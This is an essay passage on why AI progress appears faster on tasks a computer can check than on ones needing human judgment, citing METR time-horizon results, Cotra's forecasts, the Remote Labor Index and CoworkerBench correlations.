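The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

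One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming contests. Training and supervision both become slow and expensive when only an experienced person can judge the result. METR's November update included some tasks that needed this kind of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

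Progress on checkable tasks has been faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative, and by November the reported horizon was about a working week. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

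It is less clear that the gap is growing. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, also rose steeply within about a year. CoworkerBench offers some support for a lasting difference. Across 15 models, a general capability index had a correlation of 0.87 with success on most of CoworkerBench's checks, but only 0.30 with success on the checks for keeping confidences. The second figure is based on just 36 checks, so it may not hold up.

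A computer can check whether a refund page pays the right amount, but someone at the company has to decide which customers deserve a refund. Programming includes both kinds of work, and faster progress on the kind a computer can check would leave programmers spending more of their time on the other.
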